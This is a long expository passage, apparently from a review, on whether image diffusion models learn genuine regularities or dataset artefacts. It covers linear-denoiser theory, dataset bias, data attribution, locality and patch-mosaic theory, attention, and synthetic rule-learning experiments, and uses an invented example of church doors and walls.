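Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace much of the agreement to simple statistics. They start with a denoiser that can only add up pixel values with fixed weights. The best denoiser of this kind depends on the photographs only through their average and their covariance, which records how each pair of pixels varies together. Suppose that some pattern, such as overall brightness, has variance λ across the photographs, and that the noise has variance σ². The denoiser then multiplies the pattern's departure from the average by

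λ / (λ + σ²)

With σ² = 1, a strong pattern with λ = 9 keeps 90 per cent of its strength, and a faint one with λ = 0.1 keeps about 9 per cent.

Two random sets of 30,000 faces have almost the same average and covariance, so their linear denoisers turn the same noise into almost the same picture. Full-scale networks trained on these sets produced pictures that resembled those from the linear denoisers. When the researchers divided the photographs so that the average or the variance differed between the sets, the networks' pictures were much less alike.

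Random matrix theory describes how such statistics fluctuate in a limited sample. On average, a small sample has the same effect as increasing σ², so the denoiser suppresses faint patterns too strongly and pulls faces towards the average face. Fine detail therefore needs more photographs to become stable. The theory predicts results for individual pictures less well. For one set of networks, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.33, and the actual disagreement was much larger.

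This explanation makes agreement between two generators weaker evidence of what they have learned about doors. Covariance can link a dark door to a dark wall if doors appear in roughly the same place in most photographs, but it cannot represent a rule that links plank doors to rough stone of any colour. Two generators could produce similar-looking churches mainly because they share coarse statistics. To find out whether they have learned the same rule for doors, researchers would have to compare the doors themselves.

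### What the split cannot remove

In the invented census from earlier, 95 per cent of stone churches in the photographs had plank doors, compared with 60 per cent of real ones. Suppose the archive contains 1,000 stone churches and researchers divide them at random into two sets of 500. The rate in each set will be 95 per cent, give or take about one percentage point. Two generators that reproduce these rates will agree almost perfectly, and both will overstate the real rate by about 35 points. A larger archive with the same bias would bring their rates closer to each other and to 95 per cent, but would not reduce that error.

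A random split of the archive happens after the photographers have made their choices. Whatever made a stone church with a plank door more likely to enter the archive therefore affects both halves equally, and comparing them cannot reveal it. Agreement between the halves is evidence against copying, but the pairing of stone church and plank door could still be an artefact of how the images were collected.

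In defining generalisation, Kadkhodaie and colleagues separate variance, which is how much a model depends on its particular sample, from bias, which is how far models of that kind remain from the true distribution even when the sample no longer matters. Their test measures only variance. The "true distribution" in their experiment is the one behind a collection of celebrity photographs, so even a model with no bias in this sense would reproduce that collection's habits.

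*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) gives direct evidence that random parts of a collection share its habits. Liu and He split photographs from one collection into three random sets and trained a network to tell the sets apart. The network could memorise which set each photograph came from if the sets were small enough, but on new photographs it was right about 33 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

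### Naming the collection

The results are very different for collections that different people assembled. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a program guesses which collection an image came from. Their fairly simple classifier did much better than chance across 12 collections. They took this as a sign of bias, because unbiased samples of the same visual world should be hard to tell apart.

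Liu and He repeated the game with three large, varied collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, both from the wider web. Their network identified the correct collection for 84.7 per cent of new images. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent. The network's accuracy ranged from 62.8 to 92.7 per cent across all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six.

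To find out what distinguishes the collections, Zeng, Yin and Liu removed most of the information from the images and trained new networks on what was left (*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, 2024).

| What the network received | Correct collection named |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Depth maps | 73.1% |
| Maps of object classes | 69.8% |
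| One-sentence descriptions | 63.8% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The collections therefore seem to differ in what they show and how objects are arranged. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people, as one might expect from a site for personal photographs. DataComp has more single products on plain backgrounds, possibly because its makers selected images similar to those in ImageNet.

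Zeng and colleagues also trained a separate diffusion model on each collection, then used a network to identify which collection each generated picture's model had been trained on. The network was right 77.6 per cent of the time, which shows that image generators reproduce peculiarities of their training collections in new pictures.

Some of those peculiarities may have nothing to do with content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the collections' images had different original sizes, and that shrinking them to a common size leaves faint traces. Networks could still tell the collections apart when the researchers used computer-generated images without meaningful content. When they grouped real images by content, using features from DINOv2, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated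 differences in content. Liu and He's results give this some support, since a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent accuracy, far above the human average.

But grouping images by content can miss bias. If one archive of stone churches had plank doors on 95 per cent of them and another had them on 60 per cent, a program that saw only the door could name the archive correctly at most 67.5 per cent of the time. A program that grouped the pictures without knowing the archives might sort them by season or viewpoint and miss the difference in doors. Image size also doesn't easily explain the result for one-sentence descriptions, because a sentence is unlikely to preserve traces of resizing. Both explanations are probably right in part, and the 84.7 per cent is too high as a measure of differences in content.

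Neither study measured whether particular pairings of objects and surroundings differ between collections. Two collections could be easy to tell apart by their skies and still show the same kinds of doors in the same kinds of walls.

### Learning doors from separate collections

Given these findings, researchers could combine the split-data test with the earlier check of a pairing against an independent collection. They would train one generator on holiday photographs of churches, another on images from a heritage survey, and a third on pictures from cars that photograph every building along a road. They would then keep only the regularities that all three learn.

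Starting the generators from the same noise would not work well here. Wang and colleagues' uneven splits show that models then produce different images if their collections have different averages and variances, and holiday photographs probably have bluer skies than survey photographs. It would be better to generate several thousand images of churches from each model and compare how often each type of door appears with each type of wall. Preparing all the photographs at the same original size and compression would remove one irrelevant difference.

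As in the census, a regularity can have the same direction in both generators but differ in strength. If the holiday generator puts plank doors on 95 per cent of stone churches and the survey generator puts them on 60 per cent, while both put them on 20 per cent of plaster churches, researchers should conclude only that plank doors are more common on stone churches than on plaster ones.

Merging the collections before training would defeat the purpose of the test, because a generator trained on the mixture would learn a figure between 60 and 95 per cent, and nobody could tell from its pictures that the sources differed. Merging is useful for building a general system. In Liu and He's experiments, networks trained on a mixture of six collections did best on average across all six.

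Agreement among the three collections would not prove that a regularity is real, because all three might share a bias. The test can also reject true regularities if the collections cover districts with different building customs. Researchers would therefore need collections that show the same buildings in pictures chosen by different people.

Researchers could test whether the pairing is true of buildings by comparing the photographs directly, which would take less work than training three generators. Training the generators would also show which pairings they pick up and whether they exaggerate them. Zeng and colleagues' three diffusion models would be a convenient place to start, since researchers could search the models' pictures for shared regularities as well as differences.

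### Tracing a door back to its photographs

Data attribution is the attempt to identify the training images that shaped a particular output. The most direct method is to remove some images, retrain the generator and see whether the output changes. Nasr and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had trained hundreds of models on different subsets of the data to find influential examples, but ruled this out for large diffusion models because training even one cost millions of dollars.

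Some methods use less computation by estimating the effect of removing a photograph without retraining, for example by checking whether training on the photograph and training on the output would change the generator's weights in similar ways. Only retraining can confirm these estimates, and it is practical for small models but rarely for large ones. A ranked list of photographs for a door generated by a large model is therefore best treated as a list of possible influences. A list based only on similarity is even weaker evidence, because a photograph can resemble the door without having influenced it.

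Researchers can more reliably tell whether a model trained on a given image at all. Nasr and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 by comparing a model's denoising error on an image with the errors of other models, some of which had trained on that image. At one noise level, they identified 71 per cent of training images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. So training images leave detectable traces in the weights even though most never reappear in the output. The method doesn't show whether an image contributed to a particular door in a generated picture.

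Looking for individual photographs may be a mistake when the model has learned a regularity. In the experiment with 100,000 faces, replacing every training photograph with a different one barely changed the generated face, so no single photograph can have been essential to it. Similarly, if 950 of 1,000 stone churches have plank doors, removing one of the 950 lowers the rate by about 0.005 percentage points.

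Removing a whole group of photographs would be more informative. Taking out 875 of the 950 plank doors would leave 75 among 125 stone churches, or 60 per cent, as in the census. If a generator retrained on the remaining photographs produced plank doors at about that rate, the surplus would have come from the mix of photographs. If it still produced far more, researchers would have to look for the cause in the network or its training.

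## Can matching come from local patches alone?

Even with a perfectly fair set of training photographs, the doors a generator draws would still depend on how its network processes a picture. In many networks, each pixel depends mainly on a limited neighbourhood around it, a property called locality. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue that locality explains how such networks make new images. Their theory could also explain how a network with no variable for doors or walls puts a plank door in a stone wall.

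### What perfect training would produce

For a finite set of training images, the score, or direction towards more probable pictures, has an exact formula. Adding noise to training image x_i produces pictures scattered around a faded copy of it, √ᾱ_t · x_i, with a variance of 1 − ᾱ_t in each pixel. The score at a noisy picture x is then

s(x) = 1/(1 − ᾱ_t) · Σ_i W_i(x) · (√ᾱ_t · x_i − x)

Each term in the sum is a pull from x towards one faded training image. The weight W_i is the probability that x came from image i and not from one of the others:

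W_i(x) = exp(−‖x − √ᾱ_t · x_i‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t)) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − √ᾱ_t · x_j‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t))

The double bars stand for distance, measured over all the pixels. Suppose there are only two training images, and x's squared distance to the first is 2 less than to the second. When the noise variance is 0.9, the odds in favour of the first image are about 3 to 1, so x moves towards a blend of the two. When the variance falls to 0.1, the same difference gives odds of about 22,000 to 1.

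The process also reinforces itself, because moving towards an image raises its weight, which strengthens the pull towards it. By the end, one training image has a weight of almost 1, and the picture arrives at that image. More generally, the picture ends at a training image because following the exact score reverses the noising process, which started only from training images.

A diffusion model that fully achieved its training objective would reproduce training photographs at random. Its doors would suit their walls exactly as often as they do in those photographs. But models with plenty of training data rarely copy, so they must miss this objective. Kamb and Ganguli set out to explain why they miss it in such a useful way.

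### Restricting each pixel to a neighbourhood

Convolutional networks can't learn the exact score because each output depends on only a limited region of the input, and the same weights apply at every position. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible estimate of the score under these restrictions.

Limiting the reach changes the formula slightly. The distance inside W_i now compares only the patch around one pixel with the patch at the same place in each training image. Each pixel therefore has its own set of weights, so the top left of the picture can move towards one training image while the bottom right moves towards another.

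Using the same weights everywhere gives each patch more candidates, because it can now move towards a training patch from any position. Without the limit on reach, sharing weights would only let the model produce shifted copies of its training images. Networks usually surround the picture with zeros, which partly restores information about position, because a patch at the edge contains some of these zeros and so matches only training patches from a similar edge.

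Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel in the finished picture has exactly the colour at the centre of some training patch. That training patch is the one closest to the patch around the pixel in the finished picture. The result is a patch mosaic, much like the output of texture-synthesis programs from the 1990s.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The exact score can only return one of the two. With neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels, the local version can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the grid, and they are full of borders between black and white, which neither training image contains.

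In trained networks, the neighbourhood starts large and shrinks to less than about 5 pixels wide as the noise is removed. Kamb and Ganguli measured this and used the measurements to set the patch size at each noise level, so one quantity in their theory comes from the networks it is supposed to explain.

### Predicting individual pictures

To test the theory, the researchers gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures using r², the share of the variation in the network's picture that the formula predicts. For the best-predicted convolutional network on each collection, the median r² was 0.94 on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA (celebrity faces). The paper's detailed results are slightly lower in places, with 0.90 for both networks tested on CIFAR-10. All the pictures were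 small, at most 32 × 32 pixels.

The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw the wrong number of parts, a well-known fault. The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the formula produced the same mistakes from the same noise. Late in the process, when neighbourhoods are under 5 pixels wide, one part of the picture can turn into a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves are elsewhere, so each sleeve is locally correct but the total is wrong. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) describes a similar failure in generated writing, where the individual symbols are right but their sequence is nonsense.

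Attention layers break the theory's assumption of a limited neighbourhood, but Kamb and Ganguli still compared their unmodified formula with a public CIFAR-10 model that has such layers. The median r² over 100 pictures was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact score, which can only return training images. A formula can therefore reach a fair amount of agreement without explaining how the model makes new images. In the largest group of pictures, the attention network's output resembled the patch mosaic but contained a more coherent object, often with a smoother background.

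### A stone church and a plaster church

The following calculation applies Kamb and Ganguli's formula to an invented training set. It is an illustration and not a published result.

Suppose a generator is trained on two photographs, one of a stone wall with a plank door and the other of a plaster wall with a panelled door. Partway through generating a new picture, part of the wall already looks like stone, but the doorway beside it is still unclear. The question is whether a pixel in the doorway moves towards planks or panels.

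Let ᾱ_t be 0.8, which makes the noise variance 0.2, and let stone and plaster differ by 1 unit of brightness in every wall pixel. In the faded images this difference shrinks to √0.8, so each wall pixel in the neighbourhood adds 0.8 to the squared distance from the plaster photograph. If the neighbourhood contains k wall pixels, and we leave out the noise in them, the odds of planks against panels are

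exp(0.8k / (2 × 0.2)) = exp(2k)

With no wall pixels, the odds are even, and random noise in the opening decides the type of door. One wall pixel gives odds of about 7 to 1. Three give about 400 to 1, so the formula pulls the opening almost entirely towards planks. The door then matches the wall, although the formula doesn't distinguish a door from any other set of pixels. The formula only needs training patches that contain some wall and some door.

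A small neighbourhood in the middle of a wide door contains no wall, but it may overlap with neighbourhoods that do, so the choice of planks can spread inwards from the frame. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, studied how far such agreement can spread. They trained a small convolutional model on two uniform grids, one of +1s and one of −1s, and measured how strongly pairs of pixels were related at each stage. Early on, the relation spreads outwards as heat does, over a distance proportional to √ᾱ_t. It stops when patches begin to settle on particular training patches. For a fixed neighbourhood, the final distance is proportional to its width. The rate they measured in the trained model matched their theory's prediction for neighbourhoods 5 pixels wide, and a model trained on handwritten digits showed the same early pattern.

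Local patches can therefore produce matches over somewhat more than one neighbourhood, but not over unlimited distances. The theory can still explain two plank doors at opposite ends of a long stone church, because the stone beside each door is enough to make it a plank door.

The difficulty comes when buildings with the same walls have different doors. Suppose the two training photographs show stone churches that are identical except for their doors, with two red doors on one and two blue doors on the other. The wall then gives no information about the doors' colour. If the doors are too far apart for agreement to spread between them, each turns out red or blue independently, so half of the generated churches have one door of each colour, although neither photograph does. With three doors on each church, three quarters of the generated churches have a mismatch.

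A purely local generator should also fail the earlier test that turns a chapel into a cathedral, because nothing would make it enlarge the door. The door insertions in Progressive GAN don't establish whether Progressive GAN could do better than a purely local generator, since most of the examples show doors that suit the wall right next to them.

Neighbourhoods are large while the noise is heavy, so a real convolutional model might coordinate some properties of distant doors early on. Only coarse properties such as overall colour are visible at that stage. Hinges and carving take shape later, when the neighbourhoods are only a few pixels wide, so distant doors should match more often in colour than in these details. This difference would be easy to measure.

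### Where the neighbourhood comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of convolutional networks. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the training images instead. The paper measures a sensitivity field, which is how strongly each pixel of the noisy input affects a given output pixel. If the field covers only a small area around that pixel, the model is local.

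Their argument starts from the best linear denoiser, which keeps strong patterns in the images and suppresses faint ones. Its sensitivity field follows entirely from the correlations between pixels in the training images. In varied photographs, nearby pixels tend to be much more similar than distant ones. The field is therefore a blob around each pixel that shrinks as the noise fades, even though nothing restricts the denoiser to nearby pixels.

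Trained networks behave similarly. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar fields, even though the transformer's attention can connect any two parts of the picture. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of centred faces, the field of a pixel near one eye followed correlations across both eyes rather than forming a simple blob.

In the most direct test, the researchers added a faint W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net on the altered images. Once the noise was low enough for the W to stand out, the network's sensitivity field took the shape of a W. The convolutional network had learned to connect distant pixels because the W made their colours vary together.

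Lukoianov and colleagues also replaced the patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with regions calculated from the training images. They compared several formulas with the pictures from a trained U-Net whose attention layers they had removed:

| Source of the prediction | r² on CIFAR-10 | r² on CelebA-HQ | r² on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
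| Linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, trained from a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A negative r² means the prediction is worse than a constant value. Kamb and Ganguli's formula does much worse here than in their own tests. The two groups used different networks and sampling procedures, and one reports averages and the other medians, so the numbers are comparable only within the table. In the last row, a second trained network predicts the first far better than any formula does, except on faces, where the gap is small. So trained networks must have a good deal in common that none of these theories describes.

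If the training images determine the neighbourhood, local consistency is harder to separate from the effects of how the images were collected and processed. Neighbouring pixels in photographs agree partly because walls and doors are continuous surfaces, which is a fact about the world, and partly because of lens blur and resizing, which are dataset artefacts. The link between the eyes also has both sources. People have two similar eyes, but the eyes occupy fixed positions in CelebA-HQ because somebody centred and scaled the faces, while the W is purely an artefact. The network responds to all of these in the same way, so the shape of a sensitivity field cannot show whether the model has learned something about buildings.

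Whether a generator learns to match the two red doors could therefore depend on where the photographers stood. If a heritage survey photographed every church from the same angle and distance, the doors would always appear in the same two places in the frame, and the colours in those places would be correlated. A generator trained on the survey could then match distant doors. Holiday photographs have doors all over the frame, so the correlation between any two fixed positions would be weak. A generator trained on them could fail to match the doors, even though the churches and their matching doors were the same.

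*Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) accepts that locality comes mainly from the data and tries to control it by hiding parts of the images during training. This weakens the excessive correlations caused by having too few images, and so changes which pixels the model connects.

### The architecture still matters

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, think neither account is sufficient. They trained several slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and started them all from the same noise. Each additional shrinking step in a U-Net lets an output pixel depend on a larger area. With two steps, the network drew badly distorted faces. With the usual three, it drew new and fairly realistic faces, and with four it mostly copied training images.

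Other features of the network also matter besides the size of the area. Among networks with the same reach as the standard one, a version with fewer channels produced blurred faces, and a version that joined opposite edges of the picture instead of surrounding it with zeros placed facial features without regard to where they belong. Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks, in which every output can depend on every input. With 1,000 hidden units the network copied the 1,000 training faces, but with 500 or 100 it produced new images. So a network can avoid copying without locality, and the kind of picture it produces depends on its design as well as its training images.

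These networks had very little data, and differences in design may matter less with millions of images. The results are also more compatible with Lukoianov and colleagues' than they first appear. The W experiment shows that the images can shape which pixels a network connects if its design permits the connection. Levine and Weiss show how much the outcome can depend on the design. A network whose reach was shorter than the distance between two doors could not connect them directly, whatever its photographs showed. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues still describe the architecture's main role as capturing patterns of locality already in the data.

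Their theory assumes that the pattern of dependence is the same for every picture, which they acknowledge is a limitation. This matters for doors because a rule that connects one door to another, wherever the second one is, needs a pattern that changes with the content of the picture, which attention can provide.

### Attention and matching pairs

In *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) built a test that closely resembles the problem of the red and blue doors. They made 2,048 images of 4 × 4 pixels, each divided into four 2 × 2 blocks. Each colour has the same partner throughout an image. In one image, for example, red goes with green and yellow with blue, so each block contains one of these two pairs. In another, red goes with yellow and green with blue. Every pair is therefore acceptable in some image, and a block is wrong only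 if it conflicts with the other blocks in its image.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network that processes one block at a time, and another that also has a single attention layer. They generated a million images with each.

| Model | Images with consistent colour pairs |
|---|---|
| Random choice of pairs | 5.38% |
| Convolutional network | 10.88% |
| Convolutional network with attention | 64.03% |

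This is good evidence that attention can connect parts of a picture that convolution leaves independent. Finn and colleagues show why in a simplified version of the mathematics, where each patch moves towards the nearest training patch, as in Kamb and Ganguli's theory, but also towards a closely related patch elsewhere in the same picture. A red door would then make another red door more likely. Still, over a third of the attention model's images were inconsistent, and the networks and images were tiny.

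Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Palette* (2021), a diffusion system for editing photographs, filled in missing regions better with attention across the whole picture than with local attention or convolutions alone. But *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) replaced every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion with a layer that covers only a window 13 cells wide, and the pictures remained coherent.

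Scale may explain much of this apparent conflict. Stable Diffusion v1 processes part of its information on a grid of 8 × 8 cells, where a window of 13 cells covers almost the whole grid, so distant doors could still influence each other there. Coherence is also a looser requirement than matching, since a picture of a church with one red door and one blue one could easily pass for coherent.

### Why locality helps with independent objects

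Locality can be an advantage when the parts of a picture do not need to match. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes with simple solid objects. The training scenes contained one to three objects, and the models received the intended object locations. Bradley then asked for more than three objects.

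The number of objects a model could place depended on how it received their positions. A model given a grid marking every object's position could place up to seven. One given the same positions as a list of coordinates could place no more than three. A third model, whose grid marked only one randomly chosen object during training, could place two.

In the successful model, each part of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and, when the noise was heavy, on the positions marked nearby. Bradley calls this a local conditional score. To test whether it caused the model's success, Bradley built it into the third model and kept the training images and labels the same. The new model placed up to nine objects, and a similar change to the model with the list also raised its limit to nine.

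Bradley also proves that a model has local conditional scores of a certain kind exactly when its pictures divide into separate regions, each of which depends on one condition and is independent of the others. This is approximately true of CLEVR scenes, where a cube on the left doesn't affect a sphere on the right, but not of a church whose doors are all the same colour. The independence that lets a model place nine objects after training on scenes of three would also let it give nine doors different colours.

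Bradley then examined SDXL, a large text-to-image model, with a prompt for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right. Each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels, especially when little noise was left. But the words in the prompt affected different parts of the picture almost equally, and SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places.

Locality might instead exist among the network's internal features, with one group representing animals, for example, and another artistic styles. Bradley measured how similarly SDXL's internal activity responded to different words. Similarities were 0.41 to 0.47 for words from the same category and 0.27 to 0.33 for words from different categories, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.6. But the ratio for the output pixels was 1.42, so in some layers the internal features separated the categories only slightly better than the pixels did, if at all. The proposed mechanism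 also requires more than this kind of separation. Bradley presents the SDXL results as suggestive and leaves open whether local mechanisms explain how real text-to-image models combine ideas.

### When distant regions have to be connected

In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two trained diffusion transformers: DiT-XL, which generates pictures of a named class, such as golden retrievers, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which generates pictures from text. Without retraining the models, they limited attention so that each patch of the picture could draw directly only on patches within a certain radius. The class label or prompt still reached every patch.

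Zhang and colleagues compared the scores from the full and limited versions at each noise level. On a scale from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, the difference in DiT-XL was largest around 0.2, where even a large radius did not remove it. In Stable Diffusion 3, the difference was concentrated very close to 1. In each model, removing the label or prompt also changed the score most at those same noise levels. They conclude that the model needs information from distant regions mainly while it is determining what the picture shows.

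With a radius of three patches, DiT-XL's attention covers a window 112 pixels wide in a 256-pixel-wide picture. When the researchers limited attention to this window throughout generation, the model produced several small golden retrievers merging into one another, each about the size of the radius. Every region had received the label "golden retriever", and apparently each produced its own dog. Using full attention only between noise levels 0.2 and 0.7 gave a much more coherent dog than using it only outside that range. The researchers also tried a shorter period of full attention at different points in the process, and the results were best when it was centred near 0.4.

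For DiT-XL, the two methods point to somewhat different noise levels. Zhang and colleagues think the model still connects distant regions at low noise, although it no longer needs to. Their limited version is also not strictly local, because information can cross the picture in several short steps from layer to layer. And a network may behave strangely with an attention window it never had in training, so a model trained with that window from the start might draw something better than merged dogs.

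The studies of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 suggest how far the patch theory extends to large text-to-image models. Late in generation, these models seem to complete each area largely from its surroundings, so a door's texture and the way it meets the wall could well come from something like a patch mosaic. The building's type and layout take shape earlier, with help from distant regions and the prompt, and the theory was not designed to cover that stage. In *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb reports that the theory also predicts more powerful diffusion models early in their training, but people use models that have been trained for longer.

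The prompt can also make distant doors match. If it asks for a church with red doors, the word "red" can reach both doors, and they will match without any connection between them. A proper test would need prompts that mention no colour, and a generator that doesn't rewrite them to add one. Researchers could generate several hundred buildings with two widely separated doors and count how often the colours agree. They could then repeat this with attention limited to a small window, first only at heavy noise and then only at light noise. If the doors disagreed more often only when attention was limited at heavy noise, the match would depend on a connection across the building that local patches cannot supply.

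## Training on images whose rules are known

For most collections of photographs, nobody has a census of the buildings to compare them with. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing the training images with a program. They then know the rule that links one part of a picture to another, how often each combination appears and which combinations are missing, so they can check what a generator learned against these facts.

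### A sun, a pole and a shadow

Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, built four such worlds from simple shapes in 32 × 32 pixel images. Each world has a coarse rule, which is qualitative, and a fine rule, which is exact.

In the first world, a sun stands to one side of a pole and the pole casts a shadow. The coarse rule puts the shadow on the opposite side from the sun. The fine rule puts the sun's centre, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow on one straight line. Write l₁ for the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, h₁ for the sun's height above the top of the pole, h₂ for the height of the pole and l₂ for the length of the shadow. The line forms two triangles of the same shape, which gives

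l₁ · h₂ = l₂ · h₁

If the sun is 6 units to the side of a pole 2 units high and 3 units above its top, then 6 × 2 = l₂ × 3, so the shadow's length, l₂, is 4 units. A shadow of 3 or 5 units on the correct side would obey the coarse rule but break the fine one.

The second world contains two rectangles at different distances from a viewer. The nearer one must be taller, and an exact proportion links heights to distances. The third has two touching circles. The coarse rule is that their radii differ, and the fine rule is that they differ by a factor of √2. In the fourth, a small square sits above a larger one, and the fine rule is that the larger square's side is 1.5 times the smaller square's.

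Han and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each world, using 4,000 images for the sun and 2,000 for each of the others, with no captions or labels. Each model then generated 2,000 pictures. A program found the objects by their colours, measured them, and counted a picture as invalid if an object was missing. The researchers also tried to improve the results with guidance and filtering, and the table includes both.

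| World | Invalid pictures | Coarse violations | R² for the fine rule | R² with guidance | R² with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and shadow | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two rectangles | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Two circles | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Two squares | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Only one of about 5,250 valid pictures broke a coarse rule, by putting the sun and the shadow on the same side. For the fine rules, R² measures how closely the two quantities each rule connects follow a straight line. It was close to 1 in the training images, so the measuring program was accurate enough. At an R² of 0.85, the typical departure from the line is still about 39 per cent of the overall spread. The fitted lines also differed from the correct ones.

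Han and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that a model can break a coarse rule only by drawing something unlike all its training images, whereas a fine rule requires precision within the range it has seen. That seems right, but some of the coarse rules were also very easy. One required two circles to have different radii, which two carelessly drawn circles nearly always will. Another required the upper of two squares to be the smaller, and with squares of 8 and 12 pixels, the errors in size must total at least 4 pixels to break that rule. A generator that had learned relative size only roughly would pass the coarse test and fail the fine one, so the two results need not reflect two kinds of knowledge.

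The fine scores also depend on how large the shapes are drawn. Han and colleagues think the circles did worst because nothing in the layout indicates their rule. But the circles were also small, some only 3 or 4 pixels across, so a one-pixel error affects their score more than it affects the score of a long shadow.

### More training, larger networks and copies

The researchers varied the conditions for the sun and shadow world. R² rose from 0.19 after 200 passes through the training images to 0.85 after 400, then stayed at about 0.85 up to 4,000 passes. Diffusion transformers with 33 million and 130 million parameters did no better than the original 14-million-parameter U-Net, and one did slightly worse. Training on 20,000 or 40,000 images did not help noticeably, nor did using images of 64 × 64 pixels. The result for 64 × 64 images makes it less likely that rounding to whole pixels causes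 the shortfall in this world.

Ten of the generated sun pictures satisfied the fine rule to within 1 per cent, a strict standard because 1 per cent of an 8-pixel shadow is less than a tenth of a pixel. To check whether the ten were copies, Han and colleagues described each picture with 13 numbers and measured its distance from the nearest training image. They concluded that the pictures were new. However, nine of the 13 numbers describe colours, so a copied layout in different colours could also count as new. They also show the closest matches by geometry alone, which is the more relevant comparison for a rule about shadows.

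The recipe for the training images always places the sun at twice the height of the pole, which changes what the sun experiment can show. The sun's height above the top of the pole therefore always equals the height of the pole, and the fine rule reduces to l₁ = l₂. In every training image, the shadow is exactly as long as the sun's horizontal distance from the pole, so the example with a shadow of 4 units could not occur.

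So the model only had to make two lengths equal, a much simpler rule than the geometry of light, and it missed that rule. Even a perfect score would not have shown that it had learned the geometry, because it could have simply copied the distance to the other side of the pole. A better experiment would vary the sun's height independently of the pole's, leave some combinations of the two out of training, and then have the model fill in the missing shadow for those combinations.

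### Does the training objective rule out exactness?

Han and colleagues also argue mathematically that diffusion models cannot learn such rules precisely. They consider images made of separate patches, where the first patch contains a feature of strength ζ and the second contains another of strength 1 − ζ, so the two strengths always sum to 1. They prove that a simple two-layer network, trained in the usual way to remove noise, never eliminates its error in this sum. The proof assumes that the network's neurons apply a polynomial function and that each patch has many more dimensions than the network has neurons for it. They also prove a sharper result, that the sum has a constant systematic error as well as scatter, for a network with a single linear neuron per patch and small starting weights.

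The proof's most important assumption is that a separate set of neurons processes each patch. The network therefore can't use the second patch while cleaning up the first, although the second would help it work out the right strength. Such a network would be unlikely to learn the sum. Finn and colleagues' colour pairs showed how much a connection between patches can help. Han and colleagues' U-Net also has attention layers, which let it combine information from different patches, so the proof does not explain why it missed the fine rules.

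The proof identifies a limit of one kind of network, not of the training objective, although they blame the objective and call it incompatible with following rules. A model that fully achieved this objective would only reproduce its training images, all of which obey the rule.

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, guidance, they trained a classifier to distinguish pictures that obey the fine rule from those that obey only the coarse one, and used it to steer each denoising step towards the fine rule. In the second, filtering, they let the model finish and discarded the pictures that another classifier rejected. Both methods raised R² modestly in every world. The classifiers used for filtering were right only 60 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three classes. Both methods also require someone to know the rule in advance, and the rule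 for doors and walls is still in question.

### Exact rules that diffusion models do learn

More recent experiments show that image generators can learn a rule exactly. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) used images of 6 × 6 pixels, each either black or white. They divided the pixels into groups and required every group to contain an even number of black pixels. Changing any one pixel breaks the rule, so getting most of the pixels right is not enough.

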